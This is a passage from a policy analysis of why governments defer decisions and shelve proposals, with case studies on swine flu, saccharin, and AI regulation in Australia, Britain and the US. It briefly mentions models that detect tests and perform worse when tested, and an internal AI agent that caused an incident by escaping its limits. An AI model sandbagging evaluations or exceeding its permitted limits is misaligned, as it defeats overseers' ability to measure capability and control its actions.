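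One reasonable defence of the 1983 advice is that solar and wind power were very expensive, so a rapid switch would have cost far more then than it would today. The model treats the cost of acting as fixed, but that cost can fall while governments wait. Here it fell partly because some governments, such as Germany's, paid for solar panels while they were still expensive. If every government had waited for cheap panels, the price would have fallen more slowly. The committee could also have recommended something between research alone and a rapid switch, such as modest support for cleaner energy.

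### How often alarms prove false

Charney's warning was right, so his case alone is not a fair test of waiting. Critics of precaution have compiled lists of warnings they say led governments to waste money or ban useful products. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined such claims in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, found 88, and compared each with the scientific evidence and with what regulators had done.

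They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a risk that later turned out not to exist. Four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu campaign, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the American response to a corn disease. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or regulators had never acted.

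Four of the 88 cases, about 5 per cent, were false alarms. The share among all warnings may be different, because the cases came from critics' lists and nobody knows how those lists compare with all the warnings governments received. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Scientists can rarely prove that a risk does not exist, so a mistaken warning can remain unsettled for decades. A rule that cost far too much to reduce a small but real risk would not count as a false alarm.

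A more basic problem for this subject is that the review does not count mistaken warnings that regulators did not act on, which are the cases where waiting was the right choice. Hansen and Tickner give good reason to distrust lists of alleged false alarms, but their count cannot show how often an official would have done well to wait.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress soon provided $135 million.

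Vaccinations began on 1 October. The government suspended them in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Later research estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 400 among the more than 40 million who received the vaccine. The virus never caused an outbreak outside Fort Dix.

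Ford's decision was easier to defend in March than in December. The 1918 pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, so the possible harm was enormous. Flu can spread across a country faster than its government can make and deliver a vaccine, so late action might have prevented little of that harm. In the model's terms, both *L* and *h* were high.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review of the campaign, for the US health secretary. One of their main criticisms was that officials had combined two decisions they could have made separately. Manufacturers needed to start making the vaccine early, but the government could have waited to see whether the virus reappeared before vaccinating millions of healthy people.

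Some of the missing evidence came in before vaccinations began. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without a swine flu outbreak. Albert Sabin, who had developed an oral polio vaccine and at first supported the campaign, urged the government to stockpile the swine flu vaccine instead. Officials had not agreed on any result that would make them stop, and the campaign went ahead.

The drawback of stockpiling was that, if the virus had returned in November, many people might have caught it before they could get vaccinated and develop immunity. But the benefit of vaccinating people in advance fell with every month in which nobody found the virus, while the risk of side effects across 40 million injections stayed the same.

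### Telling useful waiting from indefinite waiting

Besides setting a date, an official who defers a decision can write down what evidence is missing, who is collecting it and which results would lead to action. Without that record, anyone who prefers to wait can call the results inconclusive. The 1976 campaign suggests that officials who decide to act should also write down which results would lead the government to stop.

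Saccharin is a good example of useful waiting, although Hansen and Tickner list it as a false alarm. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban because saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, ordered further study and required a warning label in the meantime, which was cheap and easy to reverse. Congress extended the delay several times, but each extension needed a vote. Researchers found that the cancers arose through a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000, 23 years after the proposed ban.

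| Deferred decision | Evidence awaited | Date for deciding | Measures during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away from fossil fuels, 1983 | Better knowledge of climate and energy | None | Research |
| Banning saccharin, 1977 | Studies of the cancer risk | After 18 months, later extended | Warning label |
| Restricting open model weights, 2024 | Evidence of extra risk from open models | None | Monitoring |
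| Federal rules for AI, October 2026 | The task force's report, due around the end of January 2027 | None | Voluntary testing |

The American task force has a deadline for its report but not for any decision that follows. A decision date can also be too easy to postpone, as in OIRA's reviews. A deadline would be stronger with a default, a measure that takes effect on that date unless officials publish a reason to do something else.

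Some AI companies already make "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance which safeguards it will add if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though the frameworks vary in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. A government could make the same kind of commitment, for instance by promising to make incident reporting compulsory once AI agents can complete a particular kind of cyberattack without help.

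The test for the threshold is the weak point, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that performs worse when tested could cross the threshold unnoticed. An official relying on such a test should therefore also set a date for deciding without it.

Governments can shorten the wait by producing evidence themselves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that a company that waits to adopt AI keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own operations, whereas a small trial lets it learn while keeping those options open. A government could similarly try a reporting rule on a few large developers before extending it to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for policymakers to build reporting systems that generate evidence from frontier developers.

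The model gives a rough idea of what such a system could be worth. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of harm during the wait, if research has only a 30 per cent chance of settling the question, waiting costs 11.1 on average, compared with 10 for acting now. If compulsory reporting raises the chance of settling the question to 80 per cent, the average cost of waiting falls to 6.6. The government could then spend up to 3.4 on the reporting system, about a third of the cost of full action, before waiting became more expensive than acting now.

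Repeated extensions need particular suspicion because the risk accumulates. A real threat with a 20 per cent chance of causing harm during one wait is well below the 47 per cent threshold in the first example, but over three such waits the chance rises to 49 per cent. An official considering a second or third extension also knows that the earlier waiting failed to settle the question, which is a reason to expect less from the next extension.

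Kupor's case for waiting to write fixed AI rules is strongest if the government collects evidence in the meantime and says when it will use that evidence. Unless the American testing centre resumes its public reports, members of Congress will have trouble telling whether the administration is still waiting for evidence or already has it.

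## Changes of government and priority, and the return of shelved proposals

When officials put off a decision, it may fall to someone who never promised to make it. Ministers change jobs, governments lose elections, and a government that stays in office can decide that growth matters more than it did a year ago. A recommendation can lose its backing in these ways without anyone rejecting it.

Slow policies are the most exposed to changes of minister. Suppose a minister has a one in three chance of leaving the post in any year, and a new law takes three years from proposal to final vote. The chance that the minister who proposed the law is still in post for the vote is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. A successor can carry on with it, but will usually want to review the work first and may get little credit for completing somebody else's law.

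### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon wrote the best-known account of why proposals stall for years and then advance quickly. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he carried out 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see some conditions as problems, specialists work out solutions (often before anyone wants them), and elections, appointments and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do.

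A policy window is a short period in which officials accept that there is a problem, somebody has a worked-out proposal, and politicians have a reason to act. The window closes when attention moves on, when a key official leaves, or when the government takes a small step and treats the matter as settled. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

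A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that their effects on policy depended heavily on who was prepared to use them. Engineers and seismologists had proposals ready when an earthquake struck, but no comparable national group advocated hurricane policy, and hurricanes produced less discussion of new policy.

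The Exxon Valdez oil spill is an example of a focusing event that revived a shelved proposal. Congress had argued since the mid-1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and the House and Senate could not agree on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which both chambers had passed unanimously.

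These theories describe past cases better than they predict new ones. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 studies that applied Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2013, and found that researchers used its concepts inconsistently. Analysts can also easily identify a window after a law has passed. After a gunman killed 26 children and staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the country was paying attention, the President wanted action and a proposal for wider background checks on gun buyers was ready, but it got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. If an analyst explains this failure by saying that the window never opened, the theory amounts to little more than the claim that proposals pass when conditions allow.

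A researcher can still check what a government's position was before an event, whether it was already changing, and what was different afterwards. Australia has published enough since 2024 for this.

### Australia's ten guardrails

In early 2024 the Australian government appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. That year's budget set aside A$21.6 million to reshape the National AI Centre and create a permanent advisory body with members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

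In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, published ten proposed guardrails. Organisations that developed or used AI in high-risk settings would have to manage its risks, test it, keep a person in charge of it, and give people a way to challenge its decisions. The guardrails would also cover developers of general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. Husic left open whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI Act. Two months later, iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* that a Senate inquiry had chosen the most ambitious option, "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses.

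By the end of 2024, the guardrails had a minister, a detailed text and the support of a parliamentary committee. Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, so no change of government threatened them. But Labor's factions divide ministerial posts among themselves, and Husic's faction had more than its share. He lost his place, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI policy, and Tim Ayres became industry minister.

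The government's priorities were changing too. In August 2025 the treasurer held a national meeting on productivity. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had just recommended a pause on the guardrails until officials had worked out where existing law fell short. Businesses, especially large technology companies, had also raised concerns.

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Johnson (2025) reports in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that Ayres put the guardrails on hold and said the government would rely on existing law while it decided their future. Ayres's wording made this a deferral with no set date, though many people described the guardrails as dumped.

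His government had two main reasons. It argued that existing law let it respond flexibly to risks as they emerged. Ayres added that this law already covered AI-related harms, with each regulator responsible for its own sector. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) also puts great weight on investment. It notes that between 2023 and 2025 companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than A$100 billion, and says part of the government's role is to make sure its policy settings attract that money.

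The first reason is sound for many harms. If a bank uses AI to discriminate against a customer, discrimination law applies whatever software the bank used, and a separate AI Act might only duplicate it. The reason is much weaker for frontier models, because laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection mostly apply after somebody has been harmed. They do not generally require a developer to let outsiders test a model or to tell the government that an AI agent has escaped its limits.

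Critics attacked the plan for opposite reasons. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, called it a "toothless tiger" and said that business had written the rules. Ted O'Brien, the deputy opposition leader, said it was "written by unions, for unions", although his colleague Alex Hawke welcomed the absence of an AI Act. O'Brien's most telling complaint was that the plan contained no national analysis of gaps in regulation. The Productivity Commission had recommended a pause until that analysis was done, and the government adopted the pause but left the analysis out of the plan.

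The government dropped the proposed advisory body in the same month, and this time it said so explicitly. The industry department told Senator Jane Hume, in answers to her questions, that "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed". A spokesperson for Ayres said "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the proposal. The department would consult experts when it needed them and rely on a new AI Safety Institute inside the department. The institute gave the government technical skills it had lacked. But the Expert Group had also wound up, so no standing panel of outsiders was responsible for asking what had happened to the guardrails.

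### The reply to the Senate inquiry

On 1 April 2026, the government answered the Senate inquiry, 16 months after its final report. The Senate expects replies within three months. The industry department had consulted 21 other agencies, which may explain part of the delay.

The Australian Government (2026) grouped its answers to the final report's 13 recommendations by theme instead of answering each one separately. It put the call for a new law in a section on safety and regulation, which covers seven of the 13. There it wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It also promised the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years and said the institute "will not be a regulator".

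A reader can infer that the government did not want a dedicated AI law, but the format makes the government's position on any one recommendation harder to determine, so the committee has to work out what the answer was before it can dispute it.

Hunter Jay, a software engineer who runs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had written to the inquiry. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay argued that ministers had ignored two dangers, the misuse of very capable models and the loss of human control over them. The charge about misuse is a little too strong, since the government did write that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape" national security risks. But it described general efforts to reduce those risks and set no new requirement for developers. Jay noted that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was in Canberra on the day the government replied,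 warning that the cyber and biological risks were serious.

### How the proposals came back

The government had begun to change direction before it knew about the Medicare portal incident. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Albanese said in a speech at Sydney University that Australia had to set its terms for AI companies now, because it could not reopen negotiations after they had built whatever they wanted. He regretted that the world had not acted in time on social media. He also announced a framework of AI standards around then.

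In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, Middleton (2026) attributes the speech partly to a dispute within Labor. Some members wanted little regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier companies, while others were far more wary of the technology. Albanese spoke just before the party's national conference and offered both sides something by supporting both data centres and rules. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, argued that the two goals were "fused" because the public would accept AI only if the government could guarantee its safety.

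On 20 August both houses of parliament set up a joint committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). OpenAI did not write to Services Australia until three weeks later, so neither the speech nor the committee was a response to the portal incident. The committee did follow the Hugging Face attack, which became public in July.

After the public learned of the portal incident, the proposals became more specific. By 24 September, experts were calling for urgent regulation, according to The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026). The joint committee's October letter, which the Prime Minister's office had marked up, cited the incident. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report incidents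 and safety findings. It also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia.

On 10 November, just over seven months after the government replied to the Senate, Albanese announced that legislation would set up a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development, and report incidents quickly.

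This went further than the recommendation in the government's own review. PM&C called the incident a "galvanising opportunity" but recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound safety reporting. A government could accept that recommendation without committing to introduce the reporting.

The incident probably sped up Australia's return to regulation and made it more specific, rather than starting it. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the new duties only as a response to the incident and leaves out the July speech. The emphasis on reporting, however, came directly from OpenAI's long silence. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said mandatory reporting would ensure that the government heard "immediately" when AI went rogue.

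What came back was also different from what the government had shelved.

| | Guardrails of September 2024 | Safeguards of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main duties | Risk management, testing, human oversight, a way to challenge decisions | Independent evaluation, security controls, published safety frameworks, rapid incident reports |
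| Enforcement | Undecided, with three options for legislation | A regulator with significant penalties |
| Position in December 2026 | On hold since December 2025 | Announced, with no date for a bill |

A focusing event tends to revive the parts of a proposal that resemble the event. The government's 2024 proposal would have covered, for example, an employer that used AI to screen job applicants. The announced safeguards do not cover such employers, so people who want those rules still need another opportunity to get them adopted.

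The 2024 guardrails would probably not have prevented the portal incident either. An internal OpenAI agent caused it while the company was training a model in California, whereas Husic's proposals mainly covered AI that organisations supplied or used in Australia. Reporting incidents to the government was not one of the ten headings. A law based on the guardrails might have given Australia an experienced regulator by 2026, but parliament would have had to amend that law to cover such an incident.

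The joint committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, by 24 November, ahead of its 30 November deadline. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supported the planned regulator, asked for a mechanism to pay creators whose work trains AI models, and wanted a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor the technology. The committee also backed data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*).

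The dedicated committee had been proposed before, in March 2025, when parliament's audit committee recommended a permanent joint committee on AI. It also asked the government to set up a working group within 12 months to consider what mandatory rules the government's own AI systems needed (Medianet (2025)). Linda Burney, then the audit committee's chair, warned that the technology would otherwise outpace the government "in the very near future".

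None of this is law yet. Labor has no majority in the Senate, but it can pass a bill there with the Greens, who wanted the guardrails from the start. The bigger risk is delay, because attention will fade and the next election is due by 2028. Albanese could lower that risk by announcing a date for introducing the bill.

### Britain's postponed AI bill

Before Britain's 2024 election, the Conservative government said it would legislate on AI only if existing measures proved inadequate, voluntary ones looked unreliable, and current legal powers could not deal with the risks. It also wanted to identify a targeted remedy first. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* compares this to putting things off until tomorrow. Ministers would judge each condition themselves and had set no date, so it was almost impossible to show that they had broken their word.

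The Commons science committee published its report on AI governance in late May, after the Prime Minister had called the election. The committee addressed its recommendations to "whoever is in Government after the General Election", as Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024) notes. This was a sensible way to protect its work from the election, but it did not oblige new ministers to read the report.

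Labour won a large majority after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the legislation.

| Date | Government position | Earliest date for a bill |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech says ministers will "seek to establish" legislation, but lists no bill | None given |
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, plans to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding | 2025 |
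| February 2025 | *The Guardian* reports that ministers have delayed the bill and want to align with the Trump administration | Summer 2025 |
| June 2025 | Kyle prefers a broader bill that would also deal with copyright | 2026 |
| September 2026 | Narayan "will consider whether" to strengthen protections | None given |

Voters had approved the promise and the government had the votes to pass it, but the government's priorities changed. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to use AI for economic growth, and a few days later a new American president who opposed strict regulation took office. There was a good argument for Kyle's broader bill, since one law can be more coherent than two, but it tied a narrow proposal on testing to a bitter dispute over copyright.

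Ministers also changed. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Narayan in February as Minister for AI Opportunities, a junior post in the technology department. By September, under Burnham, Narayan was Minister for Artificial Intelligence, attended cabinet, and worked across the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

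Meanwhile, responsibility stayed divided. At least 13 British regulators had remits that touched on AI, but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had twice introduced his own AI bills, asked the House of Lords for a government bill "now" (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*).

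The Hugging Face attack gave MPs a new reason to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, put that question to Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and requested a reply within two weeks.

On 18 November another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee chaired by Liam Byrne, published a much fuller case for legislation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British system. AISI has no legal right to test a model, and no independent body has to verify companies' safety claims. Companies do not have to report incidents or produce safety evidence before a release, and they face few controls on how they train models or use them internally. Britain also lacks agreed limits on acceptable risk, a power to halt a deployment, adequate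 safeguards for models that cannot be recalled once released, clear routes to compensation, and enough protection for whistleblowers.

Closing several of these gaps would require a regulator with legal powers, and the committee stresses that AISI is not one. The committee wants targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It accepts that each approach has limits by itself. Ministers could take this long list as a reason to spend another year designing a complete system, when a short bill could give AISI access to models and require incident reports.

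Waiting brought some benefit. Kyle's original bill would mainly have dealt with the first gap, access to models for testing. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model can cause trouble inside a company before it is ready for release, which was not a central concern in 2024. But ministers did not say in 2024 or 2025 that they were waiting for such evidence, so they deserve little credit for the benefit.

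The government's formal answer is due by about 18 January 2027 under the two-month convention, and none had appeared by early December. The cabinet committee that Burnham announced on 30 November makes senior ministers responsible for the subject, but he has not yet answered the ten points.

### The rescinded American order

In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it with a single signature on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had consisted largely of tasks for federal agencies, many with deadlines in 2024, and the agencies had finished much of the work by the time it was rescinded.

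The most important duty to end was a reporting requirement for developers. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, companies had to report on any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

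According to Stanford HAI, a research institute that tracked the order, the White House said in January 2024 that the requirement had been implemented. The institute's researchers marked it only "in progress", because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly how much information the government stopped receiving a year later.

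| Part of the 2023 order | In January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Partly in operation | Ended, and Commerce never finished its rule for regular reports |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | In force | The White House replaced them in April 2025 and kept some safeguards |
| NIST's guide to generative AI risks | Published | Still available |
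| US AI Safety Institute | Operating | Renamed, with a narrower remit |

The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and could give it a new purpose. A reporting duty has no staff or building of its own, and it ends when the legal instruction behind it ends.

An executive order avoids most of the approvals that delay a law, but the next president can also revoke it without them. Biden probably had no better choice in 2023, because Congress was unlikely to pass a comparable law. Part of his approach has since returned, with a voluntary review of new models in June 2026 and the October instruction to disclose incidents. Both depend on the decisions of one administration, so a successor could drop them just as quickly.

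### Did lobbying cause the reversals?

In all three countries, companies objected to rules that governments later shelved. That fact alone says little about cause, because companies object to most rules that would cost them money, including many that governments go on to adopt. Suppose an observer starts with an even chance that lobbying caused a particular reversal. Industry will have objected in every such case. Suppose it also objects in 80 per cent of reversals that have other causes. Learning that it objected should then raise the observer's estimate only to

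0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56, or 56 per cent.

Better evidence would be a document showing that officials changed a policy after a meeting, or a pattern of companies getting what they wanted even when other advisers disagreed.

Industry influence is most plausible as an explanation in Australia, where companies wanted the guardrails stopped and the government stopped them. Independent senator David Pocock accused officials of "basically giving us industry lines". But the Productivity Commission, which does not answer to technology companies, had also recommended a pause. The government also did not simply follow the industry, since it ruled out a valuable copyright exemption for text and data mining, which would have let developers train models on Australian work without permission.

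Britain's reported motive was its relationship with Washington. Some of the pressure to worry less about safety also came from outside industry. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee criticised the government's "disproportionate emphasis on AI safety" and warned that Britain could miss opportunities (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*).

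The same committee asked for stronger safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" (IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The committee warned of this risk but did not show that capture had occurred. A captured regulator can also favour regulation, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. At the Australian inquiry in October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

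Onwurah's letter also concerns Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI growth plan and had advised the Prime Minister. He took a senior lobbying job at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest". The case is a good reason to tighten the rules on outside jobs, but the appointment came in 2026, so it cannot explain why ministers delayed a bill in 2025. Linking the two would require evidence that the prospect of such a job had influenced earlier advice.

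Lobbying explains the least in the United States. Stanford HAI noted "pushback by companies, lobbyists, and members of Congress" against the reporting requirement in early 2024. But the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its platform that July, and its candidate won. Technology investors who disliked the order donated to his campaign and may have helped get the promise into the platform. Republicans opposed Biden's policies so broadly, though, that they would probably have repealed the order anyway.

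Research suggests that lobbying works best in defence of existing policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). About 60 per cent of campaigns to change policy failed, and the side with more money did not reliably win. Companies that opposed the Australian guardrails or the British bill were defending existing policy, so they needed only a delay and may have needed little influence to get it.

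Business can also influence a government without asking for anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that voters punish elected leaders for a weak economy, so leaders need companies to invest and anticipate what investors want. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A minister who hopes for more such projects would know, without being lobbied, that strict rules might discourage them. This anticipation could explain much of the shift towards growth in Australia and Britain, and it would leave almost no trace in a register of meetings.

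The British government publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so researchers can see which companies met ministers while the bill was delayed. The lists rarely show what anyone asked for. Comparing the dates of those meetings with successive drafts of the bill and of Australia's National AI Plan would provide much stronger evidence, but neither government has published the drafts.

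## Recommendations that are accepted but not carried out

In December 2023 GAO, the American audit office, made 35 recommendations about AI to 19 federal agencies. It asked 15 of them to correct their public lists of the AI systems they used. It also asked 12 to finish other work that a law, a presidential order or White House guidance already required (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Ten agencies agreed with all of their recommendations, and only two rejected one outright. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

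Correcting a list doesn't require a new law or offend any industry, so the obstacles that stopped the Australian guardrails and the British AI bill explain little of this delay. The agencies had mostly agreed to do the work but didn't finish it.

### From an official answer to closure

After experts deliver a recommendation, it usually has to pass through five stages. The recipient gives an official answer, names an owner and sets a deadline. The owner then sends evidence that the work is finished, and somebody checks the evidence and closes the file.

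On AI, agencies answered GAO's recommendations fairly readily but often missed their deadlines. The departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Interior all gave GAO completion dates that fell between September 2024 and January 2025, but none had completed a recommendation by July 2025. The health department agreed to both recommendations GAO made to it but had sent no update by July 2024.

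Agencies can be wrong about what they have finished, so their evidence is worth checking. Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 list of AI systems in response to one recommendation. GAO's staff compared the list with the government's instructions, found gaps and kept the recommendation open.

Whoever is responsible for carrying out a recommendation also needs staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in October 2026 that the Defense Department had listed 378 uses of AI that February. The office that oversees their responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

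GAO keeps each recommendation open until it can mark it "Closed-implemented" or "Closed-not implemented", labels explained in its *Reports & Testimonies*. A recommendation can stay closed as implemented even after the action that satisfied it is reversed. GAO had asked the White House budget office to publish a roadmap for its AI guidance. The office disagreed because President Biden's 2023 executive order already listed the tasks and their deadlines. In July 2024 GAO accepted that the order served this purpose and closed the recommendation as implemented. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, but in September 2025 GAO still counted the recommendation among the four that had been implemented.

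### How to read an implementation rate

An implementation rate is the share of a set of recommendations judged to have been carried out by a given date. GAO's *Performance* reports a general rate of 78 per cent for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, just below GAO's target of 80 per cent. GAO's own staff judge whether a recommendation has been carried out. The rate covers about 1,600 recommendations, all from a single year and tracked for five years.

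Through 2024, GAO gave agencies four years to carry out its recommendations before calculating the share implemented. In 2025 it gave them five. The rate rose from 70 per cent in 2024 to 77 per cent in 2025, but both figures appear to cover the same recommendations, made in 2020, so the rise may not show that agencies improved.

Those two figures also give a rough way to judge the AI recommendations, which were much younger when GAO counted them. Suppose agencies complete 26 per cent of the remaining recommendations each year. The share complete after *t* years is then

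1 − 0.74^*t*, which is 70 per cent after four years and 78 per cent after five.

This is close to GAO's actual record. After 19 months (about 1.58 years), the formula gives 38 per cent, or 13 of the 35 AI recommendations, but agencies had completed four. The benchmark is probably too strict, since few agencies finish much in the first months, and a new administration rewrote the government's AI guidance in April 2025. But the 2020 presidential order behind many of the recommendations was still in force, so agencies had no good reason to stop work on those.

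GAO noted in November 2026 that some agencies had since acted on AI recommendations. Others have been very slow to do what the law already required. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 and put out its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. That inventory had seven entries, so the size of the task probably doesn't explain the delay.

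An implementation rate also depends on how the auditor chose the recommendations. In May 2025 GAO had 39 priority recommendations open at the Department of Homeland Security. By July 2026 the department had carried out five, and GAO had dropped two as no longer valid and added seven, bringing the total back to 39 (HSToday's *GAO*). The department therefore carried out 13 per cent of the original list, but that rate leaves out everything it did promptly, because GAO picks its priority list from recommendations that are still open.

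GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* counts 1,662 of the 2,148 items from its work on duplication and cost savings since 2011, or 77 per cent, as "fully or partially addressed". Counting only the 1,538 that were fully addressed lowers the rate to 72 per cent. Some of the items are requests to Congress, which had 277 open GAO recommendations in February 2026. Members had introduced bills that would have dealt at least partly with 103 of them (GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026)), though most bills never become law.

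### The AI Action Plan and the Solarium Commission

The Trump administration wrote the 103 recommendations in its 2025 AI Action Plan for itself, so acceptance was never in doubt. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked each one against public evidence on 27 August 2026. The centre found that the administration had completed a public document or other administrative product for seven, partly implemented 54, and had nine in progress. The centre could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

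Those counts can be reported in very different ways. The administration had completed 7 per cent of the plan, and had at least partly implemented 59 per cent. An advocate could raise the second figure to 87 per cent by leaving out the 33 unverifiable items, while a critic could count them all as failures, though some may concern secret work.

The Wilson Center found that departments had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. It found far less evidence of results that depended on construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies. The Commerce Department, for example, had received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not publicly chosen any export packages. Under the plan, companies that make synthetic DNA were also supposed to share information about suspicious customers, but the centre found no sign that the White House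 had set up a way for them to do so.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to design a strategy against cyberattacks, made 82 recommendations in March 2020. A successor group at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, has published yearly assessments of their progress. In 2024 the group judged that the government had fully implemented 48 per cent of them. In October 2025 it lowered the figure to 35 per cent, because cuts to staff and programmes had undone some of the earlier work. The group can therefore stop counting a recommendation as implemented when the work is undone, which GAO did not do when President Trump rescinded the 2023 order.

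| Recommendations | Number | Time since they were made | Who judged completion | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of GAO recommendations | About 1,600 | Five years | GAO | 78% |
| GAO items on duplication and cost savings | 2,148 | Up to 15 years | GAO | 72% |
| GAO recommendations on AI, December 2023 | 35 | 19 months | GAO | 11% |
| Solarium Commission | 82 | Five and a half years | Its successor group | 35% |
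| AI Action Plan | 103 | 13 months | Wilson Center | 7% |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking governments or subjects, because the sets of recommendations differ in age and difficulty and the judges had different evidence. GAO, for instance, can ask an agency for internal records, while the Wilson Center relied on public ones. GAO and the Solarium group also have a stake in the result, since a high rate suggests their advice is useful. GAO sets itself a yearly target for the rate, which could tempt its staff to recommend things agencies will find easy.

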